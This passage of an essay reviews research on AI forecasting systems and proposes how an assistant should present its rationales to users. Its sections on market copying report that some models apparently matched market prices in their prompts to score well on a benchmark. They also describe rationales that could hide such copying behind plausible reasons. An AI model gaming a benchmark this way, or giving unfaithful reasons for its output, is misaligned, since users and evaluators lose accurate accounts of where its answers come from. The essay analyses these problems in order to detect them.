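In the first row the AI system is overconfident, but the reader still gains by following it. In the second row the reader starts out nearly right and would lose less by moving only slightly toward the AI's forecast. People usually discount advice, which would limit the loss here, but a persuasive argument makes them discount it less. Averaging many people's forecasts won't remove the mistake if the same argument persuades thousands of them.

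People may learn to resist an unreliable persuader. In Liu and colleagues' trivia quiz, the LLM's influence declined over successive questions, mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. But participants could sometimes recognise a wrong answer from their own knowledge. A forecaster may have to wait months for the outcome, and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the advice was good.

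## AI systems that read other forecasts and reasons

AI systems can also receive forecasts from people. A platform can show a model its users' forecasts, and a model with web access may find a market price by itself. Using this information well improves the model's forecast, but a model that just repeats the number may only give users a forecast they have already seen.

### What GPT-4 and Claude 2 did with the human median

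*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared LLM and human forecasts on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters. In the first study, the median forecast of 12 LLMs had a Brier score of 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale and the human median scored 0.19, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The second study tested whether models could learn from people. GPT-4 and Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, each made a forecast, then revised it after seeing the human median but not the reasons behind it. They had no internet access and were warned against both ignoring the crowd and relying on it too heavily.

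| Brier score (0-to-1 scale) | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| After seeing the human median | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Simple average of the model's forecast and the human median | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The models improved by 17 to 28%, but an exploratory analysis found that they would have done better still by averaging the two numbers.

The further a model was from the human median, the more it moved (correlations of 0.88 and 0.87). These correlations don't measure what share of the distance it covered, because the correlation would be 1 whether a model always moved a tenth of the way or nine tenths. We can estimate the share roughly from the Brier scores. Moving halfway would have improved GPT-4's score by 0.05, and its actual revision improved it by 0.03 or 0.04 (the paper gives two slightly different figures). If GPT-4 moved the same share of the way each time, that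 share was probably between a quarter and two fifths. The same calculation gives about a third for Claude 2.

The models seem to have discounted the crowd's forecast about as much as people discount a single peer's, even though it combined many forecasters who could read the news. They could have made up for this by moving further on questions where the crowd knew more, but if they did, they didn't do it well enough to beat always giving the crowd's forecast half the weight.

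The study had no condition in which the models revised their forecasts without seeing the median, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Both models are also long outdated, and newer ones may weigh a crowd's forecast better.

Weighting judgments by confidence can work better than a fixed half-and-half average. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* combined people and LLMs on a neuroscience prediction task where the LLMs were more accurate than the human experts. Adding a person to a team of LLMs always helped when the formula accounted for each member's confidence, but not always when it ignored confidence.

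### Smaller models that saw no benefit

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, gave three small open models a Metaculus question, then a news item, and checked whether the models' probabilities moved in the same direction as the human forecast (up, down or not at all). In one variant, the prompt also included the human forecast for that date. With this addition, agreement rose from 25% to 28% for the smallest model but fell from 35% to 31% and from 34% to 31% for the other two. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't use even a strong outside signal.

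This is a weak test of whether human forecasts help, because it measured agreement with the crowd's movements instead of accuracy. The models also answered on a scale from 1 to 10. If the human forecast rose from 61% to 64%, a model that copied it would probably have answered 6 both times and been scored as unchanged. The models were far smaller than the leading models of the time, with at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

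### Models that read one another's reasons

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that groups of LLMs fell well short of a live prediction market, where traders keep reacting to one another and to the news. It suggests that LLMs might come closer if they could also respond to one another's estimates.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, put GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5 into groups of three and gave them 202 resolved questions from a Metaculus tournament. Each model first made a forecast alone. It then read all three forecasts with their reasons, criticised them and forecast again. The group's forecast was the median.

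Some groups contained one of each model, and others contained three copies of the same model. The members either all had the same background information or each had a different part of it. The researchers scored the groups by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | Change | p |
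|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

A gain of 0.020 is small, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 61.2% instead of 60% on every question. The one significant result would also no longer be significant at the usual threshold after correcting for four tests. The contrast between the first and third rows is somewhat stronger evidence, since mixed groups improved by 0.020 while identical ones got worse by the same amount. If we treat the two results as independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eighty.

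The likely explanation is that copies of one model make the same mistakes, so reading one another's reasons only reinforces those mistakes. But as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out, the study didn't measure how much the models' errors differed. The study also always shared forecasts and reasons together, so we can't tell which helped the mixed groups.

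### Models that read human reasons

The background information in this experiment came from comments that human forecasters had posted on Metaculus. Gemini condensed them into three short pieces of information per question, which might contain facts, statistics or general context. The experiment is therefore a rare test of whether models forecast better with human reasons, although the models saw only summaries of the comments.

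The information didn't clearly help. In the mixed groups, models with all three pieces had a log loss 0.038 lower than models with none, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.114 lower to 0.038 higher, so the benefit could be zero or quite large. Schneider and Schramm read some of the models' rationales and thought those written with more information looked better. It is a familiar problem that reasons can look better without the forecast being more accurate. They suspect the summaries lost important nuance or made the models overconfident.

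This may also explain why dividing the information among the models brought no extra benefit. Pooling facts doesn't help if they don't improve any model's forecast.

Karvetski and colleagues showed with their LLM score that LLMs can extract some information from what people write, but they didn't have the LLM make forecasts from the rationales it read.

### Sharing reasons but not numbers

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, come closest to separating the effects of numbers from those of reasons, though only among AI systems. They built a panel from three copies of a small model, GPT-5.4-mini, and gave the panel up to 20 documents per question. They gave half of the documents to all three copies and divided the rest so that each copy had some that the others lacked.

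After a first forecast, each copy read the others' arguments but not their probabilities. It also received the full text of any document they had cited, and then forecast again. The final forecast was the average of the three.

The researchers compared this design with several alternatives on 250 questions from Polymarket, and with some of them on 231 questions from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. These are Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, before any correction for overconfidence:

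| What the copies shared | Documents | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and numbers | Same for all | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| Reasons only | Same for all | 0.165 | 0.243 |
| Reasons only | Partly different | 0.165 | 0.221 |
| Numbers only | Partly different | 0.169 | – |
| Nothing | Partly different | 0.170 | – |

Li and colleagues credit most of the improvement to the different documents. The FutureX results support this explanation, since dividing the documents made a difference there and withholding the numbers did not. On the Polymarket questions, however, withholding the numbers produced the whole improvement, and dividing the documents added nothing. Only the Polymarket results therefore suggest that seeing the numbers does harm.

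When the documents were partly different, sharing only reasons beat sharing only numbers by 0.004, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison was also biased towards reasons, because they came with documents the reader might not have seen. No panel with different documents shared both reasons and numbers, which is the arrangement most like a person using an AI assistant.

The evidence for herding is clearer. When all three copies had the same documents and saw one another's numbers, one round of discussion removed about three quarters of their disagreement, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. On both datasets, this panel did slightly worse than always forecasting the share of questions that resolved "yes".

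A question about whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" on a particular episode of *Saturday Night Live* shows how withholding numbers might help. Two copies forecast 68% and 72%, partly because she had recently used the word in an interview. The third forecast 22%, on the grounds that any specific word is unlikely to come up in one broadcast. After the copies exchanged reasons but not numbers, their forecasts were 28%, 24% and 23%, and she didn't say it. The first two copies were never told that they were in the majority. When all three had the same documents and shared their numbers, they settled on 68%.

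Bad arguments spread the same way. Another question was whether Elon Musk would post at least 500 times in a week, and he didn't. One copy had misread a statistic about his activity, and the others' arguments brought its forecast down from 62% to 18%. But the other two copies raised their forecasts, one from 12% to 18% and the other from 8% to 31%.

### Copying the market

Models can also copy a forecast they are shown. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and it gives many of the models the current market forecast. The institute's 2024 paper, *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities*, reported that even with this help, the best models were only about as accurate as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience.

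By October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the most accurate LLM on the market questions, ahead of several newer models. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger), the institute's own account of the results, attributes this to GPT-4.5 copying the market prices in its prompts. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. They matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference was half a percentage point. The exact matches are the best evidence of copying, because a model forecasting independently would rarely give exactly the market price.

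Copying market prices worked because the markets were accurate, even though the prices were typically about ten days old when forecasts were due. A system that looked up the latest price could have done better without any more skill at forecasting.

In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous blogger Dominus (2026) used the institute's public data to measure how much the price helps. ForecastBench runs some models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Converted from the benchmark's own index, the typical results are equivalent to these Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale:

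| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Models without the price | 0.235 |
| Models with the price | 0.102 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 0.085 |

Without the market price, the models barely beat a constant forecast of 50%. They became far more accurate when given the price, but were still less accurate on average than the price itself.

These were basic models without search tools, but the pattern extends beyond them. Of 527 sets of forecasts on the benchmark, 442 were clearly less accurate than the market price, and none was clearly more accurate once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. One anonymous system near the top of the rankings came within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove that the system copied the price, as Dominus acknowledges, because about half of the questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any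 competent forecaster would be close to the market.

A user risks counting a market price twice. Suppose someone would forecast 50% alone, sees a market price of 80% and moves halfway, to 65%. They then ask an AI system, which has copied the market price and also answers 80%. If they move halfway again, they reach 72.5%. They think they have consulted two sources, but they have given the market price a weight of 0.75. Learning where the AI's forecast came from would prevent this, and its rationale is the obvious place to look.

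### Whether the reasons explain the number

A rationale is faithful if it describes what produced the forecast. It can be true or persuasive without being faithful. For example, a model could copy a market price and then give an accurate summary of the polls as its rationale.

Sometimes models do disclose their source. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test of an AI system that forecast US interest rate decisions. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the matter. Before one meeting, the system wrote in its rationale that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A reader who had already seen those trackers would know not to treat the forecast as a second opinion. People do this too. One superforecaster on ForecastBench wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

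A model may have used a market price even if its rationale doesn't mention it. Removing the price and running the model again is a better test than reading the rationale. If the forecast falls from 80% to 55% while the stated reasons stay the same, the rationale left out a price that had raised the forecast by 25 percentage points. ForecastBench's paired runs show that prices have a large effect on accuracy, but Dominus didn't check how often the rationales mentioned them.

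Asking a model for reasons can change its forecast. Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, had Google's PaLM 2 forecast the same events twice, once with just a number and once with a rationale first. Its probabilities were consistently higher when it wrote the rationale. Most of the events didn't happen, so prompts that raised the probabilities tended to worsen its Brier score, even when they asked for sensible things like base rates or arguments on both sides.

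Neither set of forecasts deserved much trust. When Pratt and colleagues asked PaLM 2 separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it wouldn't, the two added up to only 86% on average, when they should add up to 100%. The lower forecasts may have scored well only because the model tended to give low probabilities to whichever outcome it was asked about. PaLM 2 is an old model, and newer ones may not share this bias. But the experiment shows that a model's forecast can change if it writes a rationale first, which can't happen when the rationale comes afterwards as an explanation. Developers who add a "show reasons" option to an assistant should therefore check whether it changes the forecasts.

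A model's answer about how evidence should change a forecast may be a poor guide to how that evidence changes its own forecast. When Yuan and colleagues asked a model directly whether a news item should raise a forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged, its answer matched the human crowd's movement 49% of the time. When they compared the probabilities the same model gave before and after the news, the change matched the crowd's movement 34% of the time.

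*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) notes that two models can give similar probabilities for very different reasons. In the study, an LLM graded forecasts on criteria that included how well the reasoning matched the prediction, and its grades were close to those of human raters on 170 forecasts. Such grading can detect a probability that doesn't fit the reasoning, but it can't detect when a model settled on the probability first and then wrote a convincing argument for it.

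*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) proposes replacing the usual prose rationale with a structured calculation that shows the model's starting probability and how much each factor changes it. Readers can then see which step they disagree with, which is often hard to do with prose.

The model still has to choose the size of each step. In the coalition example, a system that had seen a market price of 92% could have picked the ratios of 4 and 3 because they give that answer. The user would see correct arithmetic and real evidence but could not tell that the forecast came from the market.

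## How an AI forecasting assistant should present its reasons

How far a user should move towards an AI system's forecast depends on how accurate the user and the system each are, and leading AI systems came much closer to professional forecasters in 2026. In Metaculus's recurring FutureEval tournament, AI forecasting systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson reports that the professionals, pooled into a team, beat a team of leading bots by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a lead of 20 points on a yes-or-no question is like giving the right answer 73% when the other team gives it 60%. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 60.2%.

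The best individual professionals are still hard to beat. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to both people and bots, has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. People took the top two places in the spring Cup and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places in the next Cup, which ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The 20 August leaderboard in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) had a bot first and people second and third. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that LLMs couldn't compete with the best people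 on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

The third comparison is more disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment objected that the human forecasts all date from July 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone and updated little. Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, adds that the newer models answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters. The institute adjusts statistically for this difference but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

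These are good reasons to doubt the exact ranking on ForecastBench, but they don't apply to FutureEval or the Metaculus Cup, where people and bots answer the same questions at the same time. Hatch replies that Metaculus's professionals are not superforecasters, who work in trained teams. So nobody has yet tested the best human teams against the best current AI systems, but it would be surprising if the teams were far ahead. In Good Judgment's own example of human superiority, superforecasters gave a 100% chance that the US Federal Reserve would cut interest rates in September 2025, while an AI system briefly gave less than 90%. That is a small difference, little more than 0.01 on the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

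### Elite forecasters and ordinary users

When two unbiased forecasters are equally accurate, the best-weight formula gives each forecast half the weight, however similar their errors are. A professional who forecasts 40% and sees only a top bot's forecast of 70% should therefore move to about 55%.

Most users aren't professionals. If a user's forecasts typically miss by 20 points and the AI's by 10, the best weight on the AI is 0.8 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when the correlation is 0.5. That user should move from 40% to between 64% and 70%. These error sizes are invented, but in 2024 the best models on ForecastBench were already about as accurate as the median member of the public, and they have improved a lot since. For most people, the larger risk now is probably that they will move too little toward the AI's forecast.

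The kind of AI system also matters. The bots at the top of these tables search the news, use several models and combine their answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that such additions raised the scores of the top five bots in a fall 2025 tournament by 5 to 11 points per question. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

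The type of question matters too. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on numeric questions but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones, though Metaculus warns that these samples are small. On some subjects, people and AI systems fail together. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' famous Millennium Problems by the end of the year. AI has since solved one. If the AI and the people it was advising shared mistaken assumptions, no way of presenting the reasons would have helped a user much.

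### Asking for the user's forecast first

An assistant should ask for the user's own forecast before showing its own. The experimental support for this is moderately good but indirect, since it comes from guesses about ages and historical dates. A platform also needs the user's first forecast to measure how much the assistant changes it.

The main objection to asking users for their own forecast first is that people defend answers they have already given, which does an ordinary user more harm as the assistant gets better. Some users will also give up if the tool makes them do extra work, as Liu and Sinchaisri's players did when they had to type a code to see advice. A single slider with a "no view yet" button would limit both problems, since nobody would have to invent a number to get past the screen.

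As a compromise, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which runs a public forecasting platform formerly called INFER, recommends that forecasters use AI for background before their first forecast. They can use it to explain technical terms, summarise long reports and find base rates. The user then has information to base a forecast on but hasn't seen the AI's forecast. However, if thousands of people use the same model for background, they will all miss whatever it leaves out.

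### Evidence before the number

Putting the evidence above the number lets readers weigh it before they know what conclusion it is meant to support. This is easy to do, but I know of no forecasting experiment that changed only the order. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' panels of AI copies, where withholding the numbers helped on one set of questions and made no difference on another.

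The case against hiding the numerical forecast altogether is stronger. Ordinary users would lose the most useful thing the assistant offers, and in Ming's pilot study people strongly disliked an LLM that answered only with questions. Users also need the number to notice when it doesn't fit the reasons.

Metaculus's in-house bots already write in roughly this order. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus prompts them to give the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to "no", a scenario that leads to "yes", and finally the probability. The prompt is meant to improve the bot's forecast, but a developer who shows users the model's unedited text also puts the evidence before the probability without extra work.

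Users who want a quick answer will scroll straight to the number, so the assistant should show the most important evidence on the same screen. If the evidence is behind a button, as in Kornowicz's income experiment, many people won't press it.

### Separating old evidence from new

A display should list evidence the user probably already has, such as a market price or a widely reported poll, separately from evidence that may be new. This recommendation has the strongest theoretical support of any here, because the right joint forecast depends on how much the two forecasters' evidence overlaps. Nobody seems to have tested it on users.

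Market prices need special treatment because AI systems sometimes copy them. The assistant could show the market price, its forecast without the price, and its forecast with it. It should produce the forecast without the price by running the model again with the price removed. This roughly doubles the computation and doesn't work if the model finds the price during a web search, so the developer also has to block pages that show the price.

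The forecast made without the market price will often be less accurate, as it usually was on ForecastBench, so a user who hasn't seen the market should use the forecast that includes the price. The forecast without it is for people who have already taken the market into account and want to know whether the AI has anything to add.

An assistant can't know what each user has read. It can guess from how widely the news has spread, or let users tick the items they already knew about. Few users will bother to tick anything, but the two lists are useful even without the ticks.

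### The other side, and what would change the forecast

The evidence on two-sided arguments is mixed. They make people more sceptical, so when an assistant is accurate, a long case against its own forecast could do more harm than good. I would include only the strongest opposing argument and state that the forecast already accounts for it, so that readers don't adjust for it again.

The assistant should also name an event that would change its forecast and say by how much. For example, it might give a bill a 60% chance of passing, rising to 80% if a committee approves it this month and falling to 30% if not. These numbers must be consistent. If the committee has a 60% chance of approving the bill this month, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%, which is 60%. A reader can check that sum in seconds and will know how to update the forecast when the news arrives.

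No experiment has tested whether such statements improve people's forecasts, and for now the "if" forecasts probably deserve less trust than the main one. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions (if X happens, how likely is Y?) than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement.

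### Length

The rationale should be short by default, with sources and calculations one click away. There is fairly direct evidence that readers overrate long rationales. But nobody has compared short and long versions of the same AI rationale on forecasting questions, so we don't know whether a short rationale leads readers to better forecasts.

Shortening a rationale can also remove a fact the reader didn't know. The assistant should cut repetition and background first and keep new evidence, even if that makes some rationales longer than others. A fixed limit of 100 words would leave too little room for a question that depends on six recent events, and would allow padding when nothing new is known.

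### A track record and a range

An assistant should show its record on similar questions, because the weight it deserves depends on its accuracy. A Brier score alone is almost useless to most people, since any sensible forecaster gets an excellent score on questions that are nearly settled. The assistant should also show how a simple method, such as always using the base rate or copying the market price, would have scored on the same questions.

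Rankings and indexes are a poor substitute for comparing scores on the same questions. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024, because the index was rescaled as the pool of questions became harder. On the 57 market questions that had resolved, their Brier score was 0.083 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.100 for the market. That comparison doesn't change when other forecasters are given different questions.

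The support for showing the assistant's record comes mostly from the formula for weighing advice and the finding that forecasters' accuracy persists from one season to the next. People may still react badly to a recent miss, even when the overall record is good. Showing the user's own record alongside would help, because the right weight for the assistant's advice depends on both, but most users won't have answered enough questions for their record to be informative.

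Ranges are useful for quantities, such as next year's inflation rate. For a yes-or-no event, "70%, range 60% to 80%" is harder to interpret, because the event will either happen or not, and only the 70% affects the expected Brier score. The range could describe how much the assistant's forecast varies between runs, how much its component models disagree, or how much it expects the next month's news to change the forecast. The assistant has to state which it means. Ten runs of one model may agree closely because they all make the same mistake, so a narrow range across runs isn't a good reason to trust the forecast.

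### What a group should pool

A platform that combines many users' forecasts should save the ones they made before seeing the assistant's output, pool those, and then add the AI's forecast as a separate input. Suppose everyone moves 30% of the way to the AI's forecast after seeing it. The new average is 70% of the old average plus 30% of the AI's forecast. The platform could have calculated that without showing anyone the AI's forecast, and it could have chosen a better weight than 30%. Showing people the AI's forecast improves on this only if they respond differently depending on what they know, for instance by rejecting the forecast when they have seen evidence that the AI missed.

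Sharing reasons may well make pooled forecasts more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's teams shared reasons freely, and their pooled forecasts were more accurate than those of people who worked alone. The trial of GPT-4 assistants gave conflicting results about crowds. The support for pooling forecasts made before people see the reasons therefore comes mainly from the mathematics of correlated errors, and a platform should save the forecasts made before and after and compare their accuracy.

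Unaided users may also be too inaccurate to deserve much weight. In FutureEval's summer tournament, the top ten bots scored nearly the same as the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals. Adding many weak human forecasters to a few strong forecasters can reduce accuracy in the same way.

### One question, two displays

Suppose the question is whether an airline's pilots will strike before 31 March. The user has read that the pilots voted for a strike in January, and has also heard from a pilot that the two sides have quietly resumed talks. The user's forecast is 40%. The assistant's is 70%, and it shows this:

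> There is a 70% chance of a strike. Tensions are high, and the union has a strong mandate. The vote shows how frustrated pilots are, and many clearly feel action is overdue. Management is under growing pressure.

Nearly every sentence here restates the January vote. The user can't tell whether the assistant has other evidence or knows about the talks. The user should therefore respond as they would to a bare number, moving to about 55% if they are as accurate as the assistant, or to 64% or more if they are an ordinary user of the kind described above. They should not move further just because there seem to be five arguments, and if the assistant has a good record, they should not ignore the forecast just because its rationale is weak.

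A better display would give the same forecast like this:

| Part | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Probably known to you | About a third of similar disputes ended in a strike. The January vote doubles those odds, which gives 50%. No market price used. |
| Possibly new to you | The union has rented a strike centre near the airport (local newspaper, 12 February). Unions did this in 70% of similar disputes that ended in a strike and 30% of those that didn't. |
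| Forecast | 70% |
| Best reason against | The strike centre could be a bargaining tactic. The 30% figure allows for this. |
| What would change it | 50% if talks have resumed by 10 March (one chance in three), 80% if they haven't. |
| Record | Brier score of 0.17 on 200 similar questions (0-to-1 scale, lower is better). Always answering "one in three" would score 0.22. |

The user did not know about the strike centre and can open the link to check it. Its likelihood ratio is 70/30, or 7/3, so the user's odds rise from 2:3 to 14:9, a probability of 61%.

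The display also shows how the assistant would treat the user's private information. It would lower its forecast to 50% if talks had definitely resumed. The user has only a rumour, and if they think it has a nearly two-in-three chance of being true, the assistant's figures also give about 61%. If they trust the pilot completely, they should consider lowering their forecast to 50%.

Other users could start at 40% for different reasons. Someone who knew only about the vote, and thought it meant little, should also multiply their odds by 7/3 and get 61%, or move to 70% if the assistant's base rate persuades them that they had started too low. Someone who already knew about the strike centre has learned no new facts and should stay near 40%, unless the 70% and 30% figures convince them that they had underrated it. With the poor display, all of these users would have to apply the same rule of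 thumb.

I made up every figure in this example, and real assistants will rarely have such tidy statistics. An assistant that has only guessed a ratio should label it as a guess. Doing the multiplication would also take patience, so the display might let users tick what they already knew, enter their own forecast and see the result.

### What platforms do now

Metaculus and INFER were using AI to summarise forecasters' comments by 2024. A summary saves readers from reading hundreds of posts, but it can drop the one comment that contains unusual evidence. It can also make one piece of evidence look like twenty if it merges twenty people's repetition of one news story into "many forecasters believe".

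The RAND Forecasting Initiative's guidance puts most emphasis on having an AI criticise the user's own rationale. It suggests asking what evidence supports each claim, what would have to happen for the forecast to be wrong, and what the rationale leaves out. In its example, a forecaster gave an 11% chance that Vladimir Putin would cease to be Russia's president between May 2022 and March 2023, combining separate estimates for ill health, an uprising, removal by the elite and resignation. Anthropic's Claude pointed out that several of these estimates had no evidence behind them, and the forecaster found this criticism useful. Claude also objected that Putin might lose an election, although none was due until after the question closed.

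This use of AI gives the user criticism without a number to anchor on, an advantage the guidance doesn't mention. The weakness is that some of the advice is about presentation. The guidance recommends phrases such as "When looking at base rates…" because top forecasters often use them. Adding the phrase to a finished rationale makes it easier to follow, but it won't improve a forecast made without a base rate.

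Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) comes closer to the kind of display discussed here. Its site shows forecasts from experts, the Metaculus community and AI systems, along with written reasoning from three AI forecasting companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch). Readers can search the rationales. Showing the AI systems side by side makes their disagreements visible. But Bright Line Watch warns that the forecasts were made on different dates, so an apparent disagreement may just reflect an extra week of news.

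Specialised companies also offer conditional forecasts, according to Alexander. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks ranging from writing questions to writing reports, but always keeps people involved in forecasts for its clients.

### Reasons for rationales besides accuracy

Even if a rationale didn't improve the user's accuracy, it could still be worth showing, because many officials and executives won't act on a probability alone. *The Economist*, writing about Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting platform inside the British government, argued that the future of forecasting would depend on explainability as well as accuracy. An article in *Intelligence and National Security* concluded that the most fundamental problem was decision-makers' lack of interest in probability estimates.

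Reasons can also help readers decide what to do. An airline manager who reads that the chance of a strike is 70%, but falls to 50% if talks resume, may decide to call the union. However, Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. Strikes might be less likely when talks resume mainly because the two sides talk when they are already close to a deal. In that case, calling a meeting wouldn't lower the risk by 20 points.

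A written rationale makes mistakes easier to find afterwards. In the trial of GPT-4 assistants, the researchers could only infer from the numbers that people had misread the question about Bitcoin's hash rate. One sentence of explanation from each participant would have shown whether they had. If the newspaper retracts its story about the strike centre, anyone with the better display can remove that evidence and return to 50%. A reviewer with a rationale can also tell bad luck from bad reasoning, which isn't possible from a single Brier score.

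A forecast about events decades away, such as the long-run effects of a new technology, can't be scored in time to help people who have to make decisions now. They can judge it only by its reasons and by the forecaster's record on questions that resolve sooner.

All of these later uses depend on the rationale accurately describing how the system reached its forecast, and an AI system's written rationale may not. Developers should therefore store the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents and any market price in its input along with the text. Someone can then rerun the forecast without one of the inputs to find out how much that input mattered.
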